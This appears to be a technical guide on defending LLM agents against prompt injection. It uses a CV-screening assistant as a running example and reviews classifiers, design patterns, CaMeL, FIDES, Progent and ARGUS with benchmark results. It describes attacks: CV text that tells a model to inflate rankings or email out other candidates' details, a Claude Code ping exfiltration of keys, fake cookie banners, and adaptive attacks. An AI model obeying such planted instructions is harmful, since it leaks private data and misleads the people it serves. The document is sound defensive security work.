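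It is safer to use a topic check to trigger further checks than to approve content. Cunningham and colleagues describe an OpenAI system in which a fast classifier checks whether content concerns biology, and anything that does goes through a second check that uses more compute. If the first classifier flags too much, the system wastes some compute but does not refuse anyone.

Screening can still help. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that filters offer no guarantees, but note that an attacker has to get past both the filter and the main model. The searches of live websites also showed that most planted text is crude. Meta reports that the larger Prompt Guard 2 model prevented 81.2% of attacks on AgentDojo and reduced utility by 3%.

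A company can also use flags to detect that someone is trying to attack it. Microsoft raises a security alert when Prompt Shields blocks an attack, and Meta recommends its detector for finding patterns of misuse. One strange sentence in a CV may be a coincidence, but finding the same sentence in twenty CVs from one agency is a good reason to call the agency.

### Delay and cost

Small detectors are fast and cheap. Meta reports that, on a data-centre graphics chip, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 takes 92.4 milliseconds per 512-token segment and the smaller version takes 19.3. Groq's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* lists a hosted price of $0.03 per million tokens, so screening a million submissions of 3,100 tokens each would cost $93.

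Guardrail delays add up in an agent. Microsoft estimates 50 to 100 milliseconds for each point at which its guardrails run. If an agent makes ten tool calls and guardrails check the user's message, every call, every result and the final answer, the checks at those 22 points add one to two seconds. According to Cloudflare, an eight-billion-parameter policy model adds about 500 milliseconds per request, and more for long requests.

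Large classifiers can add substantially to the cost of running a model. The first published version of Anthropic's system increased computing costs by 23%, and the exchange classifier cost 50% more than the system it replaced. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost by first screening all traffic with a smaller classifier, which cost a third as much to run as the main one and passed on about 10% of requests. Screening 100 requests therefore cost as much as about 43 runs of the main classifier, 33 for the first stage and 10 for the second. Newer models and other optimisations brought the overall saving to a factor of 5.4.

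A probe then replaced the small classifier and passed on about 5.5% of traffic. The final system used about a fortieth as much compute as the original exchange classifier, and testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. Kramár and colleagues at Google also found that a probe combined with a language model made fewer errors than the language model alone, with about a fiftieth of the compute. However, they report that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

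### Screening the candidate's documents

The CV assistant can use a slower and more accurate check because nobody is waiting for an instant reply when a CV arrives. The application runs a detector on the cleaned text of each document before inserting the marks, since detectors probably weren't trained on text full of unusual characters. If the detector flags a passage, the application logs the flag and shows the passage to a recruiter, who reads the CV before seeing the model's summary. The flag does not change the candidate's score or cause the CV to be rejected.

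The classifier does not flag the portfolio page. A more sensitive threshold might catch the sentence about the leading expert, but it would also flag many honest testimonials.

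## Choosing a design in which untrusted content cannot trigger actions

The sentence calling the candidate a leading expert passed the file checks and the classifier, and the marks inserted in it may not work. The CV assistant can still be safe if the model that reads the sentence cannot do anything dangerous. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' guiding principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, its design must make it impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action, meaning one with negative side effects on the system or its environment. At a minimum, the agent must have no tool that could leak or corrupt data. Its output must also be harmless to whatever receives it next, such as a person who might click a link or a second model that reads the text.

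The threat model assumes that whoever wrote the untrusted text can use all of the model's tools. Willison, commenting on Beurer-Kellner and colleagues in 2025, also assumes that this person controls every word the model writes. A design that is safe under this assumption stays safe when an attack succeeds.

Privilege separation means splitting a system so that the part exposed to attackers can do little harm. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi et al., 2025) traces it to a 2003 design for operating systems. In that design, a privileged parent process kept the sensitive functions, and its unprivileged children had to request them through a narrow interface, so an attacker who took over a child gained only what the interface offered.

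Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models. Each of their six design patterns trades some flexibility for protection.

### Deciding on actions before reading

In the action-selector pattern, the model reads the user's request and picks an action from a list the developer wrote in advance. Ordinary code runs the action and shows the user the result, which never goes back to the model. If a recruiter types "show me everyone who applied for the accounting job", the model outputs a vacancy number and the name of the action that lists applicants, and the code displays the list.

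The model never sees a CV, so no CV can influence it. A hostile recruiter can still pick any action on the list with any vacancy number, so the code has to check each call against the recruiter's permissions. The main drawback is that the developer must foresee every request. The pattern also doesn't use the model's ability to read documents, which is the reason the CV assistant has a model.

The plan-then-execute pattern lets the model work with untrusted content only after it has committed to a list of steps. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the model plans two steps, reading the calendar and emailing the result to the boss's address. The application runs those steps and refuses any others. An instruction planted in a calendar entry can't add a step or redirect the email, because the plan already fixes the steps and the address, but it can change the email's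 text. The pattern doesn't protect against an instruction in the user's own request, because the model reads the request before planning.

Fixing an agent's plan in advance protects only the parts of its behaviour that the plan specifies. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to using two harmless commands, one to find files and one to move them. Planted text could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public drive. An attack may not need an instruction at all. *SPA* (2026) gives the example of a plan that runs exactly as the user intended, but transfers money to an attacker's bank account. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) distinguishes control-flow integrity, which means the agent takes only actions in the approved plan, from data-flow integrity, which means the outcome also stays within what the user authorised.

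Planning in advance is hardest when what the agent will encounter is hard to predict. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) applied the idea to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planning model never sees the screen, so it must write a branch for every situation it can predict, such as a cookie banner appearing. Its plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for tasks in AgentDojo. The resulting agents kept at most 57% of the performance of the best unrestricted ones.

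Attackers could no longer introduce new actions, but they could influence which branch the agent took. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie banner, and the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site. This did not violate control-flow integrity, because the click was in the plan.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof, to establish when an agent with a fixed plan can leak data. Dongol compares the agent with a hypothetical copy that runs the same plan but never obeys untrusted content, and counts a leak only if the attacker learns something the copy would not have revealed.

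One theorem shows that an agent leaks nothing extra, whatever its plan, if it permanently loses every tool an injection could call by the time it first reads untrusted content. The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single call, that the model does not use a secret to decide when to obey an injection, and that the attacker sees the contents and order of the agent's messages but not their timing.

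Withdrawing the tools later is unsafe. If the agent reads a hostile email, then a secret, and only then loses its email tool, it may send the secret before the tool is gone. Removing the tool between the email and the secret is also too late, because the agent may already hold private data from an earlier session. The CV assistant's model should therefore lose any email tool before it reads the first CV, and ordinary code has to send the shortlist instead. Dongol also points out that an agent with no working tools would pass the test, so developers have to measure usefulness separately.

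### Isolating each document

Even with a fixed plan, one document can affect how the model treats another. The map-reduce pattern addresses this in two steps. The map step gives each document to a separate model session that has no tools that could cause harm. The reduce step combines the answers, using either ordinary code or a second model that accepts only answers in a safe format.

Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues have a separate model session read each file and answer only whether it is an invoice. Malicious text in a file can cause that file to be mistaken for an invoice and sent to accounts, which an attacker could also achieve with a fake invoice, but it can't cause any other file to be sent.

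The developer or user has to decide in advance what to ask about each document. In a version that summarises product reviews, each session sorts one review into categories such as "good price" or "easy to use", and anything that fits no category is lost. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest asking a model to propose the categories first.

### A privileged and a quarantined model

Map-reduce is a special case of an older idea. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two models and a controller, which is ordinary software. The privileged model has the tools and reads only trusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. To summarise a user's latest email, they work as follows:

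1. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it under the name `$VAR1`, and tells the privileged model only the name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model.
3. The controller stores the summary as `$VAR2` and reports that it is ready.
4. The privileged model writes a reply containing the name `$VAR2`, and the controller substitutes the summary when it displays the reply to the user.

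The privileged model handles the email without reading it. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model.

The contents of a variable are still untrusted. If the quarantined model extracts an email address from a document, it may return the attacker's address, and the controller will send a message there if the privileged model's plan uses that variable as the recipient. A drafted reply can hide private data in non-printing characters. In Dongol's model of this pattern, the attacker decides how the quarantined model answers, and the answer can depend on everything in the query, including secrets. The controller should therefore give the quarantined model only the document it needs to read.

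Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. The protection fails if the developer lets untrusted text reach the privileged model even once, or if the user pastes hostile text into a request.

### Writing the plan as a program

The code-then-execute pattern has the privileged model write a complete program before anything reads the untrusted data. For the CV assistant, the program might contain these lines:

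```
for cv in applications(vacancy=12):
    years = read_number(cv, "years of relevant experience", 0, 50)
    save(cv.id, years)
```

Here `read_number` calls a quarantined model and accepts only a whole number in the given range. A program can express loops and conditions that a plain list of steps cannot, and other software can track where each value came from and where it goes. Google DeepMind's CaMeL is a working system of this kind.

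This pattern has the same weaknesses as a fixed plan. Planted text can alter the values that pass through the program, and the model has to anticipate everything the program will encounter. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the pattern to an agent that answers questions from a database. The agent writes code to query and analyse the data, and no model reads the results, so text planted in the database can't influence a model. But this also means the agent can't tell whether the results answer the question.

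### Removing the user's words

The first five patterns mostly deal with content from third parties, but a hostile user can still write instructions in the request itself. Context minimisation removes the user's text from the prompt once the model no longer needs it. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a customer asks a chatbot for a quote on a car and adds an instruction to offer a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query for current offers. The application then deletes the customer's message, so the model writes its answer from the query results alone.

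The customer can still influence the query, so the code has to restrict what a query may retrieve. A summary of the message can also preserve an injected instruction. For example, a medical chatbot might summarise a patient's symptoms for a doctor, then rewrite the doctor's reply for the patient. If the summary is still in the prompt during the rewrite, it may contain part of an injection. Deleting the summary first prevents this, but the model then can't adapt the reply to what the patient said.

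### Three designs for the CV assistant

The simplest CV assistant puts the recruiter's request, the job description and every CV into one prompt, then asks the model for a ranking and summaries. The model can compare candidates directly, and the recruiter has no extra work, but each CV can influence everything the model writes. A candidate could hide a sentence in their CV instructing the model to rank them higher or to ignore anyone who had worked for a particular company. If the model could also send email, the candidate could instruct it to send out the other candidates' details.

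A second design combines map-reduce with a planning model:

1. Before opening any CV, the application gives the job description and the recruiter's request to the planning model, which proposes scoring criteria. The recruiter approves or edits them.
2. For each candidate, the application starts a new session of a reading model. This model receives the criteria and that candidate's cleaned and marked documents, and has no tools or saved memory.
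3. The reading model returns three fields: years of relevant experience from 0 to 50, one of five degree levels, and a score from 0 to 10.
4. Ordinary code checks the type and range of each field. If a reply is invalid, the code tries once more, then passes the CV to a person.
5. Ordinary code sorts the candidates, adds their names from the application form, and emails the shortlist to the stored address of the hiring manager.

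Many model providers can enforce such a format during generation by allowing only tokens that fit it. The check in step 4 is still worthwhile because it adds almost no overhead and does not depend on the provider.

The reading model can give only 51 × 5 × 11 = 2,805 different replies, so a developer could print them all and confirm that none is an instruction. A free-text reply of just 100 lower-case letters and spaces has 27¹⁰⁰ possible values, or about 10¹⁴³, and many of them are instructions. The worst reply the fixed format allows is 50 years of experience, the highest degree and a score of 10. No reply can change the recipient, reveal another candidate's CV or lower another candidate's score.

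Developers will be tempted to add a fourth field in which the model explains its score in a sentence. This brings back free text, so no other model may read the explanation. Even if only the recruiter reads it, the candidate may have influenced its wording.

An applicant can still raise their score with a dishonest CV. An invented job or the sentence about the leading expert might raise it from seven to nine. Someone has to check shortlisted applicants' claims, as employers did before they used language models.

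The design also makes scoring coarser. With 300 applicants and only eleven possible scores, an average of 27 people share each score. The code could break ties by years of experience, or the developer could use a scale from 0 to 100. The larger scale would increase the number of possible replies to 25,755, but they would still contain only harmless numbers and degree levels. The reading model also assesses each candidate separately, so it may score one higher than another with the same record.

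The third design adds summaries. The planning model writes a template before any model reads a CV, such as "Candidate A has B years of relevant experience, C more than the next candidate". It also writes a short program that calculates the values. If the first two candidates have eight and five years of experience, the program sets C to 8 − 5 = 3, and ordinary code fills in the sentence. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an injection can't reach the planning model, but can still make a reading model report too many years of experience. They suggest showing the recruiter which part of the CV each value came from.

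Template summaries are dull, and they leave out anything the template did not anticipate. For example, the summary of a candidate who rebuilt a hospital's booking system during a flood would list only eight years of experience and a master's degree. The application can show the recruiter the original CV next to the summary, since displaying it to a person does not give its text access to any tools.

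### Restricted data types in practice

The CV assistant can use fixed fields because ordinary code makes the final decision. Many agents, however, need a model to decide what to do next based on untrusted content. Willison's sealed variables do not help these agents, because the privileged model cannot read the content and so cannot base a decision on it.

Jacob and colleagues let the quarantined model send the privileged model four kinds of value: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, and choices from a list that the developer has checked. It can also send several of these values in a list, which they keep short because a long list of numbers could spell out a sentence, with each number standing for a letter. A single number with unlimited digits could do the same, so it is worth setting a range for every number too.

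The first of three agents built this way shops online. Its quarantined model reads each product review and returns two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. The privileged model receives only the number of reviews and the median of each score, so one hostile review among many has little effect.

The second agent arranges meetings by email. Its quarantined model turns the other person's messages into a list of time slots and stores the meeting's description in a variable that the privileged model can't read.

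The third agent fixes software bugs using reports that anyone can write. Its quarantined model returns the bug's category, an estimate of the fix's size, and a list of suspicious places in the code. It identifies each file by its position in a numbered list, so it never has to send a filename. A planning model then uses this information to explore a clean copy of the code and writes three possible plans in ordinary language. This free text is safe because the planning model has not seen the bug report. A quarantined model that has seen the report picks the best plan, but can return only the plan's number.

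The results below show the share of tasks each agent completed without an attack, and the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, restricted types | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, restricted types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Arranging meetings | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
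| Fixing bugs | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, and Jacob and colleagues measured them only as a check. How useful the agents remained depended on the task. A meeting time fits into a field without losing anything important, but a bug report often contains an explanation that no list of categories can capture, and the third agent succeeded about a third less often.

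The method does not prevent deception. A false bug report can send the agent to the wrong part of the code, just as a false CV can earn a high score. Choosing the fields is also difficult, and took considerable testing for the bug-fixing agent.

### Channels that still carry text

Some developers split the agent in two but let the parts exchange ordinary text. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) tested such a split on an email assistant. One part, the reader, sees the emails and can only store a summary. The other, the actor, can send email but sees only the summary. Cheng and Tsao also had the reader write its summary in JSON, with fields for the sender, subject, body summary and action items.

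The attacks came from LLMail-Inject, a public challenge run by Microsoft that drew 461,640 submissions. Cheng and Tsao filtered these and removed duplicates, leaving 22,899 attacks that had worked against the models in the challenge. They ran these against a single undefended agent using GPT-5-mini, and 649 (2.83%) succeeded. They then tested each defence on those 649.

| Design | Successful attacks out of 649 | Attack success rate |
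|---|---|---|
| One agent, no defence | 649 | 100% |
| One agent, JSON summary | 92 | 14.18% |
| Reader and actor, plain summary | 2 | 0.31% |
| Reader and actor, JSON summary | 0 | 0% |

Separating the agents helped far more than changing the format. With a single agent, the model that reads the hostile email can also send email, however it formats its summary. JSON did particularly badly when the attacker wanted confidential budget figures, with 28.3% of those attacks still working.

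The zero is weaker evidence than the zeros for restricted types. The body summary is free text, and some injected content got into the reader's summaries in 63.7% of cases. The actor did not act on it in these tests, but nothing in the design prevented it from doing so. The attackers had also written their messages to fool a single agent, so they had no reason to make the instructions carry over into a summary. Cheng and Tsao did not test attacks written for the new design or report how well it handled ordinary email. The obvious improvement is to replace the free-text fields with fixed ones wherever the task allows.

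*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) keeps the free text but makes it very short. An "explore agent" reads everything, including the history of a "safe agent", so it needs to send the safe agent only what is missing. It does this in hints about the next step, each at most 100 or 200 characters long. A detector checks each hint, and the safe agent's instructions describe hints as untrusted background information.

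Twin Agent recovered the usefulness that stricter designs had lost. On 232 bug-fixing tasks with GPT-5.2, it solved 62.5%, while the undefended agent solved 61.2% at about half the cost. A split that allowed no communication solved none, because the agent making the changes had no information about the bug. On AgentDojo, using a smaller Google model, Twin Agent completed 62.9% of tasks and CaMeL 30.9%. Hu and colleagues had reduced the number of times CaMeL could retry a failed plan, but CaMeL's original paper reported only about 35%.

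Hu and colleagues tested an adaptive attack. They used a program to search for hints that might lead the safe agent to carry out the harmful action, then planted text telling the explore agent to copy those hints word for word. The explore agent copied them every time, and the safe agent carried out the harmful action in 11 of the 232 tasks (4.7%). None of the 11 attacks worked again in five repeat runs, so success depended partly on chance, but an attacker who can file many bug reports will eventually succeed.

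The defence relies on the observation that current models are hard to hijack with a short text, and it has no formal guarantee. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues proposed letting a coding agent see method names of up to 30 characters from untrusted documentation. Willison raised a similar doubt about this proposal, saying that a creative attacker might fit a harmful suggestion into a name that short.

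### How to choose

The choice depends mainly on what information the application needs from untrusted content before it acts. If it needs none, an action selector is enough and is the easiest design to check. If the content only supplies material for an action the user has already specified, the model can write a plan or a program before it reads the content. The plan should fix every recipient, amount and destination, so that untrusted content can fill only the parts where a false value would do little harm.

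When the content determines which action comes next, the developer should try to write down the facts that the decision depends on. If those facts can be expressed as numbers or choices from a fixed list, as meeting times can, restricted types give strong protection with few drawbacks. Otherwise, the developer has to accept a less capable agent or a channel that carries some text. A text channel is easier to justify when someone can undo the agent's actions, as when the agent edits a copy of some code and a programmer reviews the changes before using them.

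Any of these designs should handle separate documents in separate sessions, and context minimisation is worth adding wherever the user may be hostile. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that no single pattern will suffice for every threat and recommend combining patterns. They also advise building agents for specific applications, because a developer who knows the task can rule out most actions in advance.

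Developers can use Willison's working assumption to test a design on paper. They write down the worst reply the reading model could give, then trace its effects through the rest of the system. In the second CV design, that reply puts an unqualified person on the shortlist. If the reading model instead wrote a paragraph for another model that could send email, the worst reply might cause that second model to send any candidate's details to anyone.

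The CV assistant can use an action selector for the recruiter's routine requests, a separate reading session for each candidate, and templates for the summaries. If the recruiter asks a new question, such as who has managed a team, the planning model can propose another field and the reading models can reread the CVs. Some questions, such as which of two portfolios has the more original style, do not fit into a field. A model without tools could compare the two and show its answer to the recruiter, but either candidate's text might influence what it writes about the other, so the answer should not change anyone's score.

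## Enforcing permissions outside the model

The CV assistant's planning model never reads a CV, but it can still pick the wrong tool, and a hostile recruiter can write its instructions directly. Ordinary code therefore has to decide whether each tool call may run. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model as an operating system treats any program. The program can request anything, but code it cannot change grants or refuses each request.

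### Running with the user's rights

When a recruiter asks about a candidate, the model outputs a call such as `get_candidate(id=812)`. The application takes the recruiter's identity from the login session and adds it to the call. If the model supplied the identity, a recruiter could prompt the model to supply a colleague's. The database then returns the record only if this recruiter may read it, as it does for the software's ordinary pages. For this check to work, the company has to stop using the single account that covers every department. Overnight scoring jobs, which run with nobody logged in, can use an account that covers one vacancy.

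The user's rights are still too broad for most tasks. A recruiter is allowed to email anyone who has applied to the department, so an injection could make the model email those applicants when the recruiter asked only for a summary. The application should also limit the tools to the task. For a summary, it offers the model one tool, which reads one job application, and refuses any other call the model outputs.

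Permissions need to restrict the values passed to tools as well as the tools themselves, because the danger often lies in the values. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but it ran `ping`, which tests whether a computer is reachable, without asking. An instruction hidden in a code file made the agent read secret keys and ping an address that contained them. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker's server. A rule limiting which addresses `ping` may contact would have stopped the attack.

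### Reference monitors and labels

Security engineers call the code that makes these decisions a reference monitor. Narisetty and colleagues trace the idea to a 1972 study by J. P. Anderson, which set three requirements: every request must pass through the monitor, the untrusted program must not be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify.

In the CV assistant, only the service behind the monitor should hold the password for the email server. If the agent could run code and read that password, it could send email without going through the monitor. The agent also must not be able to edit the monitor's rules file. A language model that judges whether each call looks safe would fail the verification requirement, because nobody can check in advance which calls it will allow.

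A monitor that examines only the current call cannot determine whether an address came from the recruiter or from a CV. Integrity labels supply this information. In the simplest scheme, each piece of data is labelled trusted or untrusted, and anything computed from a mixture is untrusted. A 1977 model by K. J. Biba adds two rules: a program that reads untrusted data becomes untrusted itself, and an untrusted program may not change trusted data. Narisetty and colleagues apply both rules to agents, so a session that has read a CV may no longer take consequential actions.

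Confidentiality labels record who may read something. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use sets of people for this. Suppose Alice, Ben and Carla may read one candidate's file, while Ben, Carla and Dev may read another's. Only people in both sets may read a comparison of the two:

{Alice, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

Sets of possible authors combine by union instead. If the same groups could have edited the two files, any of the four people could have influenced the comparison.

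### CaMeL

Suppose a recruiter asks the CV assistant to find the new address in a candidate's latest email and send the interview times there. The email also contains a hidden instruction to send the shortlist to an attacker. CaMeL, the Google DeepMind system that turns a request into a program, has its planning model write something like this before any model reads the email:

```
message = latest_email(candidate=12)
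address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the new address", message)
send_email(to=address, body=interview_times(candidate=12))
```

Willison (2025) walks through a similar program in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. CaMeL runs it in a custom interpreter for a restricted version of Python. The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL's designers call these tags capabilities. Here `message` came from outside the company, and `address` was computed from `message`, so both have an untrusted source. When the program reaches `send_email`, the interpreter checks the tags against the policy for that tool. A typical policy allows known addresses and asks the user about any others.

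The hidden instruction cannot add a second email to the finished program, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The original dual-model design would have sent the interview times to that address, whereas CaMeL stops and asks the recruiter.

With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks covered by its threat model succeeded. According to Narisetty and colleagues, it used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. The drop in solved tasks is much larger with less capable models, because the model has to write a correct program without seeing the data. The CaMeL paper lists the need to write and maintain policies among its limitations. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary users can write and maintain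 them.

### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES lets the model decide on one step at a time. It stores each untrusted field in a variable, as in the dual-model design, while the planning model still reads the trusted fields. Without these variables, applying Biba's rules would make the whole conversation untrusted as soon as the agent read the candidate's email, and the agent could no longer send anything.

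To carry out the recruiter's request, the planning model uses an isolated model to extract the address, and FIDES stores the result in another untrusted variable. The planning model then passes that variable to the email tool as the recipient. FIDES checks the labels of the call and its arguments separately. The planning model made the call in a trusted conversation, but the recipient is untrusted, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient blocks the email. If the recruiter had typed the address, the policy would have allowed the message, even if it quoted the candidate's email. A separate check ensures that everyone who receives the email is allowed to read its contents.

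The planning model can also open a variable, but the conversation then takes on that variable's label. Costa and colleagues allow a policy to make an exception for restricted data types, such as a yes-or-no answer about whether an email requests a meeting.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent and none once FIDES enforced its policies. The table shows the share of tasks each design completed when not under attack. The middle column is for an agent that applies the same kind of policies but labels the conversation as a whole.

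| Application | Ordinary agent | One label for the conversation | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four applications, compared with 84% for the ordinary agent. Some of this loss comes from the model and should shrink as models improve. GPT-4o often confused the variables, and using OpenAI's o1 raised the travel score from 41% to 68%. The rest comes from the policies. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and carry out the instructions in it, which the labels are meant to prevent.

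The perfect security result also depended on unusually good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, but a developer has no such list of the fields attackers will use.

### Progent

Developers can insert Progent between an existing agent and its tools, whereas CaMeL and FIDES require them to rebuild the agent. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a monitor that compares each tool call with a list of rules about the tool's name and arguments. Each rule allows or forbids certain calls. Progent applies the forbidding rules first, and blocks any call that no rule allows. For the recruiter's request, the list might begin with this rule:

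`allow read_email when candidate == 12`

A language model writes the starting rules from the user's request. It does not know the candidate's new address yet, so it may leave out the email tool. After the agent has read the message, the model proposes a new list that allows email to the address it found. By then the model has read untrusted text, so Progent does not simply accept the proposal. It uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions, to find out whether the new rules permit any call that the old ones did not. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that the rules *P* allow, an updated list *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

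*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Any other update needs approval. This applies to a rule for the candidate's new address as well as one for the attacker's, so the recruiter has to tell them apart. The check also cannot fix starting rules that are too permissive. If they allowed email to any address because the request involved sending an email, the attacker would not need an update.

On the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o, Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% with little loss of utility. On ASB, another agent benchmark, it cut attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests, Shi and colleagues had Progent approve every update to its rules automatically to imitate a careless user. The starting rules alone reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed those rules and every proposed expansion, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of updates needed a decision.

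*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that a hostile tool result may lead the model that writes the rules to relax them. The solver detects any such change, but detection helps only if whoever approves updates sometimes rejects them.

### An independent test of Progent

The main results for CaMeL, FIDES and Progent come from fixed sets of attacks that predate these systems. Defences inside the model also did well on such tests until researchers attacked them adaptively. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues therefore tested Progent with an adaptive attack on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that both ran the agent and wrote the rules. Progent's designers had already run their own adaptive attacks with GPT-4o and reported attack success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%.

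The new attack described the harmful action as a routine step the user had already authorised, to try to get the rule-writing model to permit it. Narisetty and colleagues used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo applications and ran the experiment three times.

| | Undefended | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
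| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The office tasks can't show whether Progent works, because every attack on the model failed in them even without a defence. In the other tasks, the average attack success rate was 38.7% without a defence, 6.4% with Progent and 4.0% under the adaptive attack.

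Oddly, the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues think its gentler wording may have made the agent less likely to obey, so the low figure could reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They did not test attacks optimised by a program, or attacks that use only calls the rules already allow. They describe the result as consistent with the idea that fixed checks outside the model are harder to defeat than detectors, but not as proof of it.

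Runs with Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, and the agent completed two-fifths fewer tasks. Shi and colleagues had found almost no drop in completed tasks, but GPT-4o wrote the rules in their tests, and a 7-billion-parameter model probably writes worse ones.

### Accepting values from verified sources

Progent also did badly with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks depend more on what the agent discovers as it works, so the small model does not fully explain its poor results. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that an undefended agent completed 46.7% of its tasks and one with Progent completed 6.7%. The paper's own system, also called ROPE, completed 36.7%, with an attack success rate of 0.3%.

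ROPE gains this flexibility by using identities that other software has already verified. Before the task starts, a language model reads only the user's request and trusted facts about the account, and specifies where each sensitive value may come from. The permitted sources can include the request itself, a verified source the user named, or the user's protected records. Ordinary code then records the origin of everything the agent reads. Before any call that changes something or sends data out, the code checks that each sensitive value appears in full in a permitted source.

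The recruiter told the CV assistant to use the candidate's latest email. If the mail system can confirm that the email came from the account on her application form, ROPE can accept the new address in it without asking anyone. It would reject an address from a stranger who had signed the candidate's name. It would still wrongly accept one from someone who had broken into her email account.

Asking the user earlier can also avoid a decision in the middle of a task. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* describes COBRA, which protects agents that operate a computer through its screen. To stop attacks like the fake cookie banner that Foerster and colleagues demonstrated, COBRA gives each branch of the agent's plan a list of permitted sites and tools, with limits on the values passed to them. Separate proxy programs block everything else. If the plan needs a security-critical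 value that no trusted source can supply, COBRA asks the user for it while the planning model is still writing the plan. The recruiter would have to copy the address from the email, but would do so before any injection could influence the agent.

### Several agents

Companies often divide work among agents, with one taking the user's request and passing parts of it to others. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect the whole system. In the paper's demonstration, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, and an attacker has hidden an instruction in the database that holds the applicants' data. A coordinating agent gets the data from a database agent, has it summarised, and passes the summary to a notification agent.

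The hidden instruction does not change the plans of the database agent or the coordinator, because neither planning model reads the data. But the coordinator inserts the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treats that message as its user's request. The notification agent's planning model therefore reads the attacker's instruction as trusted text and adds a step that emails the applicants' details to an outside address.

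Peters-Gill and colleagues fix this by splitting the message into instructions, which the receiving planning model reads, and data, which arrives in variables with its record of origin attached. The interpreter rejects any call whose instructions include text from a tool result.

Five models each faced 949 attacks per set-up on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Average attack success was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0.0% with the split messages. The 0.2% is low partly because the attacks were not written to cross between agents. On a separate benchmark without attacks, protecting the agents individually lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Splitting the messages lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest models.

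### The operating system

A monitor that checks tool calls cannot track what happens inside a tool. If an agent is allowed to run a test script, the monitor approves one call, and the script can then open files and connect to websites. Kashyap and colleagues put their monitor, ARGUS, in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Every program must go through the kernel to open a file or connect to a website.

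ARGUS works out the agent's permissions from the user's typed request and rules set by an administrator. If the user asks the agent to fix a failing test in a folder, the agent may change files there, but it may not use a website just because one of those files mentions it. When a program tries something that could do harm outside the task, such as an upload, ARGUS pauses the program until the action passes a check. If the check fails, ARGUS stops only that program, and the agent can try another way to finish the task. ARGUS also marks programs that have read passwords or keys, along with any files they then write, so it can catch a theft spread over several steps.

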